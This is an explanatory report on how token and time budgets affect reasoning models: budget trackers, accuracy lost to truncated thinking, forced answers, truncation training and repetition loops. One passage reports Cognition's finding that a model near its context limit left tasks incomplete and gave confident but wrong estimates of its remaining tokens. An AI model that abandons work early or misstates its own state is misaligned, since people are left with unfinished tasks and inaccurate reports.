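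- The smallest budget a developer can set is 20,000 tokens, so the feature doesn't suit a short question.

Anthropic advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget before choosing one. It suggests starting near the 99th percentile, which only one task in a hundred exceeds, and then testing higher and lower budgets. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models support the feature, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Code don't.

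### Agents that finish too early

Knowing about a limit can also make an agent stop before it needs to. Cognition noticed this in September 2025 when it adapted its programming agent, Devin, to use Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) describes the model as the first the company had seen that was aware of its own context window.

When the model judged that it was near the end of its context window, it summarised its progress and moved more quickly to finish the task. This was useful when space was short, but the model also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term isn't evidence that the model felt anything.

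The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and it gave these wrong estimates as precise numbers. Instructions at the beginning of the prompt weren't enough to keep it from finishing early, so Cognition had to add reminders at both the beginning and the end.

Cognition also tried turning on a version of the model with a one-million-token context window while limiting Devin to 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. This suggests that the shortcuts depended on the model's estimate of its available space rather than the amount of text already in the window. However, Cognition didn't publish any measurements, and the version with the larger window might have differed in other ways.

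Early on, the model ran many tool calls at the same time, which used up the window faster, but it became more cautious as the window filled. Near the end, it wrote more notes for itself and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own memory system, Devin performed worse because the notes left out important details.

This comes from one company's experience with one model, and later Claude models may behave differently. It does point to a risk with any advisory budget, because a visible countdown could encourage a model to finish early, even though accurate numbers could also correct its wrong estimates.

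### Agents that don't use what they have

An agent that doesn't know its budget can also stop too soon. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Google, tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent could call each tool a limited number of times, and the run ended when the agent answered or reached either limit.

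The researchers built a Budget Tracker, which adds a short message after each tool result. The message lists how many calls the agent has used and how many remain, and includes an instruction to make the best use of the remaining calls. The following results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions about information that is hard to find online.

| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Average pages opened | Cost per question |
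|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| Without the tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| Without the tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| With the tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

When the limit rose from 30 calls to 100, the ordinary agent made less than half a search more on average. It often stopped with most of its calls left and room in its context window, because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. An agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool was about as accurate as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, and it cost 31% less.

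When both agents were allowed 10 calls, the tracker raised accuracy by 2.5 points, but the agent using it opened nearly twice as many pages and cost 31% more. The tracker made the agent use more of a small allowance, so it saved money only compared with an agent that had a much larger allowance.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The ordinary agent's accuracy rose by 2.1 points when the limit went from 30 to 100, although it made barely any more tool calls. The results across models are stronger evidence that the tracker helps. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, it improved the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on all three sets of questions. The gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 points, and some were no larger than the variation between runs.

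The tracker also includes initial advice to the agent on how to use its tools at different budget levels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the numbers from the effect of the advice.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that doesn't show the agent a running count. Whenever the agent offered an answer, the software sent a message that it still had tool calls left and should explore more sources. This resembles adding "Wait" to a model's thinking. The messages improved the ordinary agent's accuracy at first, but the gains levelled off. With the tracker added, accuracy kept rising past that point.

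Their more elaborate system, BATS, plans its search around the remaining budget. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking step compares it with each condition in the question. If some conditions are still uncertain and the agent has enough calls left, it continues along the same line. If the answer contradicts the question, or too few calls are left to investigate further, the agent abandons that line and tries another. The run still ends when the agent uses up its allowance for either tool, and a language model then chooses the best of the checked answers.

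### Limits measured in time

Some limits are set in seconds or hours instead of tokens. The amount of thinking a time limit allows depends on the speed of the hardware and any delays in the tools. At 50 tokens per second, a model can generate 3,000 tokens in a minute. At 25 tokens per second, it can generate only 1,500. If a tool call takes up 40 seconds of that minute, even the faster model can generate only 1,000.

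A language model can't observe these delays directly. A tool result that took 40 seconds to arrive can look exactly like one that took half a second. To know how much time has passed, the model needs timestamps, a countdown or a clock it can check.

A request with long thinking can also time out before the model finishes. For this reason, Anthropic recommended batch processing for older Claude models when the thinking budget was above 32,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, that much thinking takes nearly 11 minutes. Anthropic also required streaming, which sends the response in pieces as the model generates it, when the output cap was above 21,333 tokens. If the connection fails, the developer may not receive any of the codes that explain a normal hard cut.

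Software can meet a deadline without relying on the model to track time. The method in *ThinkJev*, for example, produces a usable decision at each checkpoint. If a deadline arrives after 1,100 tokens of thinking, the program can use the decision from the 1,024-token checkpoint.

Agents have to act before a deadline as well as think. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests this in a cooperative game in which teams of models have to deal with a bomb. It ran Qwen-3.8-Flash through the same 216 games at three thinking settings. The teams succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 thinking tokens and 59.7% with no cap.

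Capped thinking reduced timeouts from 75 to 41, but games lost through wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. Limited thinking helped more teams act but didn't make their actions more accurate. Removing the cap led to far more successes, but the number of teams that never acted rose from 36 to 51, more than half of the remaining failures. Some of these teams may have spent too long thinking, although the totals can't show why a particular team didn't act.

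The time available also mattered in OpenAI's ExploitGym results, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often with a six-hour limit than with a two-hour one. Neither set of results shows whether a model can judge how much time has passed. To test that, researchers would have to ask the model for an estimate during the task and compare it with the actual time elapsed.

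## How much accuracy is lost when thinking is cut short?

The loss in accuracy depends on how many responses the limit interrupts and how often unfinished reasoning still leads to the right answer. It also depends on what the shortened thinking is compared with. A model with thinking turned off usually needs far fewer tokens, so under a tight limit it can be more accurate than the same model with thinking on, even if thinking would give better results under a higher limit.

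### Finished and unfinished responses

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. They gave the model the same output cap with thinking on and off, and cut off any response that reached it. The "tax" is the accuracy a model loses because its reasoning takes up room that the answer needs.

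The score with thinking on has two parts:

accuracy at the cap = F × c + (1 − F) × t

F is the share of responses that finish within the cap, c is the accuracy of those responses, and t is the accuracy of the unfinished ones. With a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished and 99.0% of them were correct. Of the other 62.6%, the grading software counted 31.8% as correct:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

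With thinking off, the model scored 93.1% and used an average of 152 tokens, compared with 460 tokens with thinking on. With a cap of 256 tokens, it scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on, because 98.6% of the thinking responses hit the cap.

The formula has to match the observed score, since every response either finishes or doesn't. It is useful for showing where accuracy is lost, which here is almost entirely in unfinished responses. The problems the model finished quickly were probably the easier ones, so the 99.0% doesn't mean that it would have solved nearly all the others with a larger budget.

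An unfinished response normally has no final answer, so the grading software looked for a boxed result or a label such as "Final answer:", and otherwise took the last number in the text. This favors the thinking mode, because it can give credit for a response that a user would have seen break off partway through the reasoning. If every unfinished response counted as wrong, the score at 512 tokens would be 37.0%.

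Nie and colleagues report a much lower figure, below 6%, for grading without this search. They seem to have counted only responses with an explicit "Final answer" label, which 6.1% had. If so, this grading would also reject most of the finished responses and exaggerate the effect of the cut.

In these tests the model always chose its most probable next token. The gap also appeared in a trial of 200 problems with random sampling, where the model scored 62.0% without thinking and 5.0% with it at a cap of 256 tokens.

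### The cap at which thinking begins to win

Let n be the model's accuracy with thinking off. Thinking wins when F × c + (1 − F) × t is greater than n. Solving for F gives the share of responses that must finish:

F > (n − t) ÷ (c − t)

With the GSM8K figures at 512 tokens, this is (93.1 − 31.8) ÷ (99.0 − 31.8), or about 91%. The crossover cap is therefore the one at which roughly nine in ten responses can finish. About 93% finished within 2,048 tokens, and at that cap the model scored about the same with and without thinking. Thinking used nearly five times as many tokens, an average of 744 compared with 153.

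A developer can estimate the crossover from a small trial that records response length and how often finished and unfinished responses are correct. Nie and colleagues did this with 20 random samples of 50 GSM8K problems, and their predicted scores at different caps were off by about 3.5 points on average.

The estimate is less reliable for caps far from the one used in the trial, because a longer unfinished response is more likely to contain the answer already. On MATH-500's competition problems, the accuracy of unfinished responses rose from 17.8% at 1,024 tokens to 36.5% at 2,048. Treating this accuracy as constant gave a prediction about 12 points away from the real score.

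### How task difficulty moves the crossover

The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking on minus its accuracy with thinking off, in percentage points. The middle column covers five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests. These tasks include working out dates and tracking objects as people swap them.

| Output cap | GSM8K | Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks | MATH-500 |
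|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | −69.5 | −33.3 | −12.4 |
| 512 | −36.2 | −20.6 | −34.4 |
| 1,024 | – | −1.4 | −41.8 |
| 2,048 | about 0 | +11.0 | −13.6 |
| 4,096 | – | – | +2.4 |

The model became more accurate with thinking than without it at a cap between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and between 2,048 and 4,096 on MATH-500. At the smallest cap, the gap on MATH-500 was narrow only because the model did badly in both modes.

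Difficulty affects the crossover in two opposing ways. Harder problems require longer reasoning, so fewer responses finish within a given cap. But the model also scores lower on them without thinking, so fewer responses need to finish for thinking to score higher. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the model scored 75.1% without thinking. At 512 tokens, Nie and colleagues measured 95.0% accuracy for finished responses and 27.5% for unfinished ones. At those rates, only about 71% of responses need to finish for thinking to match the score without it. This helps explain why thinking began to improve accuracy at a lower cap there than on GSM8K, where the model scored 93% without thinking.

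The individual tasks differ in the same way. On questions about dates, with a cap of 1,024 tokens, the model scored only 52.8% without thinking and 16.4 points higher with it. On questions about cause and effect, the model still scored 3.7 points lower with thinking than without it at a cap of 2,048 tokens.

The exact crossover on MATH-500 is uncertain. With thinking on and a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 44.0% in one run and 54.8% in another on different hardware. The table uses the second run, which had a matching test without thinking.

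### Model size or habit?

Nie and colleagues conclude that larger models lose more accuracy when thinking is cut short. With a 512-token cap on GSM8K, Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% with thinking and 95.5% without it. Only 0.7% of its thinking responses finished within the cap. The 77.1-point gap between the two scores is about twice Qwen3-8B's.

However, the two models also belong to different generations. Qwen3.5-9B is barely larger than Qwen3-8B, but it scored only 15.5% with thinking at the same cap. Its median response with thinking on was 993 tokens, compared with 540 for Qwen3-8B. In a separate trial on 120 problems, Qwen3-32B, from the same generation as Qwen3-8B, scored 60.0% with thinking and 98.3% without, a gap of 38.3 points that is close to Qwen3-8B's 36.2. How long a model has learned to think may therefore matter more than its size.

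A long-winded model can need a high cap even for easy questions. On 200 GSM8K problems with a 4,096-token cap, Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.5% with thinking and 98.0% without. With thinking, it finished 147 responses and got 144 of them right, but only 31 of the 53 unfinished ones counted as correct.

### A separate pass for the answer

To recover some of this loss, Nie and colleagues give the answer its own token allowance. Their method, IRIS, needs no extra training. On MATH-500 it works as follows:

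1. The model tries the problem without thinking, with up to 512 tokens. If it finishes, the software keeps the answer.
2. Otherwise, the model starts again with thinking on and a limit of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. If it finishes, the software uses that answer.
3. If the model reaches the limit, the software gives the unfinished reasoning to the same model with thinking off, which has up to 256 tokens to answer.

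The table compares IRIS with simpler methods at the same limits. One of these methods follows the first two steps of IRIS but then extracts an answer from the unfinished text instead of running a new pass.

| Method | Accuracy with a limit of 2,048 | Accuracy with a limit of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Thinking on | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| First two steps, then extraction | 55.0% | 71.8% |
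| IRIS | 67.2% | 74.0% |

The separate pass helped most at the lower limit, where more responses were unfinished. On 106 harder problems where every attempt at thinking hit a 1,024-token limit, extraction gave the right answer 10.4% of the time and the separate pass 35.8%. Unfinished reasoning can therefore be useful even before it states an answer.

With a 4,096-token limit, Qwen3.5-27B scored 79.5% with the separate pass and 45.0% with extraction on samples of 200 MATH-500 problems. A version for the 8B model that allowed 512 tokens for the answer and retried failed extractions scored 78.8%.

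IRIS sometimes uses more tokens than the model without thinking and is less accurate. With the 2,048-token limit, IRIS averaged 1,573 tokens per problem and was slightly less accurate than the model without thinking, which averaged 585. On GSM8K, IRIS scored 91.4% with 204 tokens, while the model without thinking scored 93.1% with 152 tokens and a 512-token cap.

Voting is another way to use the tokens. Nie and colleagues had the 8B model answer each MATH-500 problem five times without thinking and took the most common answer. This scored 76.6% using 2,685 tokens, while the improved IRIS scored 78.8% using 2,645. The difference in scores is small enough to be chance. The IRIS token count also excludes about 1,290 tokens of unfinished reasoning that the separate pass must process as input.

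### Forced answers from newer models

A forced transition should lose less accuracy than a hard cut. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured the remaining loss in seven newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from five multiple-choice tests of science, medicine and general knowledge.

The researchers let each model finish its reasoning, saved the text, and used it to work out what would have happened at smaller thinking budgets. If the model had finished within the budget, they kept its answer. If not, they cut the reasoning off at the budget and made the model choose an answer option based on what it had written so far. For five of the models, they sent the unfinished reasoning in a new request with thinking off and told the model not to do any more work. For gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3 Flash, they closed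 the thinking block and added "Answer:", so the model only had to supply a letter.

They also gave the unfinished reasoning to Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI that scores a fixed list of options without writing any text. Jev received the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The costs in the table are estimates and include both the reasoning and the answer.

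| Thinking budget | Accuracy, forced answer | Accuracy, Jev answers | Cost, forced answer | Cost, Jev answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 68.0% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% | 22.2% | 19.1% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% | 38.3% | 34.5% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% | 88.3% | 84.1% |
| Uncapped | 76.9% | – | 100% | – |

When thinking was cut at 1,500 tokens, forced answers lost 5.2 points of accuracy and Jev's lost 1.1. The average cost of 1,000 questions was $4.44 without a cut, $1.46 with forced answers and $1.29 with Jev. The percentages in the table are higher than those calculated from these average costs because the table gives cheap and expensive models equal weight.

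The averages include many questions that the budget didn't affect. About 42% of the runs were still unfinished at 1,500 tokens. On those runs, forced answers were right 56.4% of the time, and Jev's answers were right 65.0% of the time.

The loss also varied greatly between tests:

| Test | Uncapped | Forced answer at 1,500 tokens | Jev at 1,500 tokens | Jev without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
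| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.3% | 72.9% | about 82% | 78.3% |
| SuperGPQA (many graduate subjects) | 66.3% | 59.7% | 64.7% | 56.2% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level medicine) | 48.9% | 47.5% | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 86.1% | 84.3% | 87.4% | 84.5% |

Forced answers lost 15.4 points on GPQA Diamond and less than 2 on each of the medical tests and MMLU-Pro. On SuperGPQA, the loss was only 1.6 points for easy questions but 15.6 for hard ones. The loss can be small even on a test with low overall scores. Of the five tests, the models scored lowest on MedXpertQA, but thinking beyond 1,500 tokens barely improved their answers.

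These results are for multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess and only has to give one letter as its answer. The loss could be larger for a proof or a program, which the model still has to write after its thinking ends.

### Why Jev did better

Much of Jev's advantage comes from how well it answers without the reasoning. It scored 68.0% from the questions alone, more than the seven models scored when forced to answer after 500 tokens of thinking. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, it did better without the reasoning than the models did when forced to answer after 1,500 tokens. Wang and colleagues can't rule out that Jev saw some of these public test questions in training.

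OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna improved on the forced answers much less than Jev did. When it chose from the same unfinished reasoning, it scored 72.9% through an interface that returns only a choice and 72.5% as an ordinary language model. Both scores are about one point above the forced answers, so simply handing the reasoning to a second model explains little of Jev's advantage.

The amount of text each model read doesn't explain Jev's lead either. When the original models and Jev both received only the last 1,000 tokens, Jev was still about 8 points ahead on the unfinished questions. How the models were made to answer may matter more. Across all questions, Jev led by 7.2 points for the two models that only had to complete "Answer:" and by 2.9 for the five that received a new request. The two groups contain different models, though, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

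Using a cheaper model may be better than interrupting an expensive one. On the four tests where Wang and colleagues could compare them, GPT-6 Luna at low effort cost less than every combination of a reasoning model and Jev at 1,500 tokens, and was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, Luna scored 85.1% for $0.31 per 1,000 questions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with Jev scored 84.5% for $4.27.

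Using the same budget for every task also gives up some of the possible saving. Wang and colleagues used part of each test to choose a budget for each model and the rest to check it. They usually chose 500 tokens for every model on MMLU-Pro, but between 4,000 and 32,000 on GPQA Diamond. With Jev answering the unfinished questions, these budgets cut the cost by 63.3% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on average. Consulting Jev every 500 tokens and stopping when its answer looked settled raised the saving to 71.3%, but the average loss rose to 0.6 points, and the loss on GPQA Diamond was 2.6 points.

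### Thinking and not thinking at equal token cost

In the zero-token row of Wang and colleagues' results, the models had to choose an option immediately, so the row isn't a normal test of a model with thinking off. In a fairer comparison, the model can write a short solution in its answer.

In 2025, Ma and colleagues compared the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model with and without thinking, under similar token limits. To skip thinking, they began its response with a thinking block that contained only a sentence saying it had finished thinking. If the model reached the limit in either mode, they forced it to give its final answer. With about 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with thinking on problems from the 2023 AMC, a high-school maths competition.

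Skipping thinking generally gave better results below about 3,000 tokens, while thinking gave better results on a single attempt at around 3,500. The better choice therefore depends on the token limit even when the model is made to stop thinking and answer, as it does when the output is simply cut off. The exception was LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where thinking did better even at low limits. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because skipping the thinking block saved few tokens there.

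When the model had two or more attempts at each problem, it was more likely to get at least one right without thinking than with it, even at the higher limits. That helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Software can check formal proofs. For ordinary maths problems, the researchers chose the answer in which the model was most confident. On a set of olympiad problems, many short attempts in parallel were more accurate than one long attempt and finished in about a ninth of the time.

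*An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested much tighter limits on 30 open models. It compared cutting responses off at the limit with inserting a message 25 tokens earlier that began "Time's Up!" and asked for the final answer. The message improved accuracy for every type of prompt on GSM8K and MATH-500, until the limit was high enough for most responses to finish.

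Even with the message, models trained to think at length did worse than some models with no thinking mode. When limited to 150 tokens per GSM8K problem, Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models without a thinking mode, scored 88.8% with its best prompt, while the R1-Distill model of the same size scored 76.7%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, they were nearly equal, at 95.9% and 94.5%.

Both models did best when prompted to give a quick answer first and then check it. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 56.3%, with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, to 88.8%. The R1-Distill model gained only 4.4 points because it began with a thinking block regardless of the prompt. An interruption reduces accuracy less if the model has already written down a possible answer.

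### When partial reasoning is worth more than none

Partial reasoning is useful if it changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Wang and colleagues counted both kinds of change by comparing Jev's choice from the question alone with its choice after reading some of the reasoning.

| Point in the reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
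| 10% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 12.0% | 4.9% | 7.0 points |
| 100% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 9.2 points |

The percentages are shares of all the answers, and Jev read only about the last 1,000 tokens before each point. The first tenth of the reasoning raised accuracy by 8.6 points on MedXpertQA but lowered it by 0.4 points on GPQA Diamond. Reading the end of the complete reasoning raised GPQA Diamond accuracy by 10.9 points. So an early cut removes most of the benefit on GPQA Diamond, possibly because the decisive calculations come late. On medical questions, the first few sentences may already identify the relevant facts.

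The value of partial reasoning also depends on what the model could do without it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 500 tokens of thinking raised the models' own accuracy from 53.4% to 65.5%, because the alternative was an immediate choice with no working. On GSM8K, the alternative was a short but complete solution, and partial reasoning lowered accuracy. Nie and colleagues let Qwen3-8B think for 256 tokens, then gave it that partial reasoning and up to 256 more tokens to answer without further thinking. It scored 67.6%. Without the partial reasoning, it scored 87.0% and used an average of 147 tokens.

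The partial reasoning may have misled the model or started it on a longer solution than it needed, but the scores don't show which. They do show that reserving tokens for the answer doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. On easy problems, discarding a short piece of unfinished reasoning and starting again with thinking turned off can work better than continuing from it.

IRIS did better than majority voting when Qwen3-8B's direct answers mostly disagreed. On 415 of the MATH-500 problems, at least three of the model's five answers without thinking agreed. The majority answer was right on 88.9% of these, compared with 83.1% for the improved version of IRIS. On the other 85 problems, voting was right only 16.5% of the time and IRIS 57.6%. Some of the IRIS answers came from thinking that had finished, so the difference isn't due to partial reasoning alone. Using the vote when at least three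 answers agreed and IRIS otherwise raised overall accuracy to 83.6%, with an average of about 3,500 generated tokens per problem.

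## Does forced truncation produce degenerate output?

Forced truncation can produce degenerate output, but often doesn't. Some models keep reasoning after the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker, or write much longer answers to make up for the missing thinking. NVIDIA removed both problems from one of its models by training it on truncated reasoning. Repetition loops usually begin before a response reaches its limit. Forcing the model to move from thinking to answering can produce an answer when the response would otherwise contain none.

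### Why a forced marker is unusual input

In ordinary training, the end-of-thinking marker comes after finished reasoning. In the worked solutions used for fine-tuning, it follows a result or a last check, and in reinforcement learning the model writes the marker itself. Neither method trains the model to answer from an unfinished calculation.

A forced transition inserts the end-of-thinking marker at a point where the model may have given it a very low probability. If the marker has a probability of 0.00001 in the middle of a sum, the model would stop there about once in 100,000 attempts, but the software makes it stop there every time. The resulting sequence is off-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, so the model's training is a less reliable guide to what it will write next.

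The model might present a result that it hasn't worked out, because it has learned that a tidy solution follows the marker. Or it might go on calculating in the answer, because it has also learned that unfinished calculations continue.

Forced truncation gives the model an unusual input, but the output won't necessarily be bad. Language models often handle sequences that weren't in their training data, and ordinary text contains many examples of people who break off their working and give a best guess. A marker after a line that states a result also looks much like a normal ending, so it is less unusual than one inside an equation.

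The argument doesn't apply to hard cuts, because the model writes nothing after the cut and so never has to continue from an unusual sequence. A hard cut can still leave a sentence or a program incomplete.

### Thinking that continues after the marker

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (August 2025), a report on one of the smaller models in NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron family, compares the model's behaviour before and after training on truncated reasoning.

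When the thinking block reaches the budget, NVIDIA's software waits for the next line break before inserting the marker, so that the model can finish its sentence. Cutting it off mid-sentence might cause more faults. If there is no line break within 500 tokens, the software inserts the marker anyway, so a budget of 2,000 tokens can allow up to 2,500.

Before the training on truncated reasoning, the model had two faults:

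- It wrote longer final answers when its thinking was restricted. NVIDIA describes this as compensation for the lost thinking.
- It sometimes generated a second end-of-thinking marker after the software had inserted the first, as if the thinking block were still open.

NVIDIA calls a response well-formed if it contains only one such marker. Before the new training, the share of well-formed responses dropped sharply at short budgets. Afterward, the model consistently produced well-formed responses and no longer lengthened its answers to compensate.

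Forced truncation can make the answer longer without making it worse. If the software interrupts a calculation, the model may need the extra length to finish it correctly. But the user probably set a budget to save time or money, and the extra tokens reduce that saving.

The second fault can cause errors in software that separates thinking from the answer. Qwen's sample code splits the output at the last marker, so it would treat everything between the two markers as thinking. Software that splits at the first marker would show that text to the user as part of the answer.

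Counting markers misses cases where the model keeps reasoning in its answer without writing a second marker. Answer length can reveal these cases, because the extra reasoning would make answers longer. Both measures improved, so the training probably did more than teach the model to omit the second marker.

### How NVIDIA trained for truncation

NVIDIA added the truncated examples in the last of three rounds of supervised fine-tuning. It took worked examples from several subjects, cut off their reasoning abruptly at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and kept the original final answers. About 5% of the data used after pretraining contained truncated reasoning.

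The result supports the off-distribution argument. At a given budget, the model had about the same room to reason before and after this training, so a lack of reasoning alone can't explain the faults. They went away after the model was trained to answer from unfinished reasoning. However, the same round also trained the model on long inputs, which could have contributed to the improvement if the earlier version hadn't had that training.

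NVIDIA kept the method for its next generation of models but changed the details. It trains these models to work with thinking budgets, according to the overview, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) give the training recipes.

| Model | Share of examples with truncated reasoning | Length after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 2 | About 5% | 1,000 to 2,000 tokens |
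| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3% | Varied at random |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12%, in a separate stage of 350 training steps | Varied at random |

The shares aren't directly comparable, because the 12% applies only to one short stage at the end of fine-tuning. Random lengths may prepare a model for a wider range of budgets than cuts between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA also changed the source of the reasoning. Many of Nano 2's examples, including those for maths, science and programming, came from a DeepSeek model. For Super's extra stage, NVIDIA collected responses from Super itself and truncated some of them, so the examples resembled the unfinished reasoning that the model would have to answer from during use.

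*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning with truncated attempts can come to treat the training budget as a hard limit and gain less from a larger budget later.

### A small model that kept correcting itself

Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar fault in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They fine-tuned it on 525 worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens each, full of phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They then trained another version with reinforcement learning that rewarded short correct answers and penalised incomplete ones.

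They tested all three versions on GSM8K's grade-school problems. The model could think for 256 tokens and then had up to 512 more for its final answer. For comparison, they also let it write up to 32,000 tokens with no separate limit on thinking.

| Version | Incomplete, with 256 thinking tokens | Average tokens, with 256 thinking tokens | Incomplete, with no separate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% | 224 | 0.8% |
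| Fine-tuned on long solutions | 75.0% | 638 | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 268 | 0.9% |

The count of incomplete output includes both thinking that stopped before reaching a boxed result and final answers that were cut off, so it doesn't show how often the model ignored the request for an answer. The token averages are a better indication. The fine-tuned model averaged 638 tokens, of which at most 256 can be thinking, so its final answers must have averaged at least 382. The original model averaged only 224 tokens for thinking and answer together.

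In one example, the fine-tuned model gives the correct answer, 18, to a question about a woman who sells eggs. It then writes "However" and starts to discuss whether she will run out of eggs on the third day. The output reaches the limit in the middle of a sentence. Grading software that looks for a boxed number could still accept this response, but a user would see an answer followed by an unfinished argument against it.

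This model learned to keep checking from long worked solutions, none of which trained it to stop early. This fits NVIDIA's result, although such a small model may have more trouble than a large one following a request for an answer.

Forced continuation can also leave output incomplete. When the software used "Wait" to extend the original model's reasoning to 16 steps, the share of incomplete steps rose from 20.1% to 51.2%.

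### Answers in the wrong format

A forced answer may also be unusable because it doesn't follow the requested format. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning of open-weight models at up to eight points between 0 and 2,048 tokens. At each cut, they inserted only the marker and let the model answer a multiple-choice question.

Models differed widely in how often they gave invalid answers after their reasoning was cut off. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave invalid answers after 39% to 54% of the early cuts. Qwen3.5-9B gave at least one invalid answer for 1,163 of 1,800 reasoning traces. Other models gave valid answers at nearly every cut.

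The 65% figure for Qwen3.5-9B is the share of pieces of reasoning that failed at one or more cuts, so the failure rate per cut could be much lower. If each of eight cuts had failed independently 12% of the time, about 64% of the pieces would have contained at least one failure.

Models can also give invalid answers without being truncated, and an invalid answer may still be coherent. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking off gave prose without an option letter in 8.1% of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to give a usable answer in 26.2% of calls at its largest thinking budget. To show that truncation causes the failures, researchers would have to compare each model's failure rate when truncated with its rate on the same questions when it finishes thinking.

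### Loops that begin before the cap

Repetition loops are the most obvious kind of degenerate output. The model writes the same passage again and again until something stops it. In Tarunokusumo and Cunha's study, for example, the small Qwen2.5 model got stuck repeating one subtraction.

In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured how often loops accompany overflow. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen3, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, OLMo 3 Think and two NVIDIA reasoning models, one of them specialised in programming. The models attempted programming tasks from six benchmark settings with an output cap of 32,000 tokens.

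Overflow was rare on simple tasks and common on hard ones. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses overflowed, using the entire allowance without leaving the thinking block. NVIDIA's general reasoning model overflowed on 27.7% of tasks even in EvalPlus, a benchmark of fairly simple coding tasks. Larger Qwen3 models overflowed much less often than smaller ones.

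Several models also overflowed often when asked which input would make a short function return a given result. That answer takes only a few tokens, so long programs weren't the main reason for the overflows.

Loops appeared in 94% of the overflowed responses. The figure ranged from 85% to 100% for most models and was 62% for OLMo 3. The cap can't have caused these loops, because the software applies it only after the model has written the text. Without a cap, the loops might have gone on longer.

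It is less certain that loops used most of the tokens. The researchers' software took the last 64 characters of the reasoning, looked for an earlier copy, and traced the repeated pattern backwards. It counted a loop if the repeated text covered at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. In English, 2,000 characters is about 500 tokens, less than 2% of the token budget, so a model could have used most of its tokens on ordinary reasoning and begun to loop only near the end.

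The same method makes another of the study's results hard to interpret. Among responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens but still gave an answer, 99% had no detected loop. The software checks for a loop only at the end of the reasoning, so it would miss the earlier repetition if a model escaped a loop and went on to finish normally. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show that models almost never escape from loops.

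However, 22% of the responses that used more than half of the allowance for reasoning contained no detected loop. In those cases, the model may have been exploring a hard problem, or repeating itself in different words, which the software can't detect.

### Greedy decoding as a possible cause

Twist and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next token. Many applications instead choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so they sometimes pick an unlikely token, which can break a loop.

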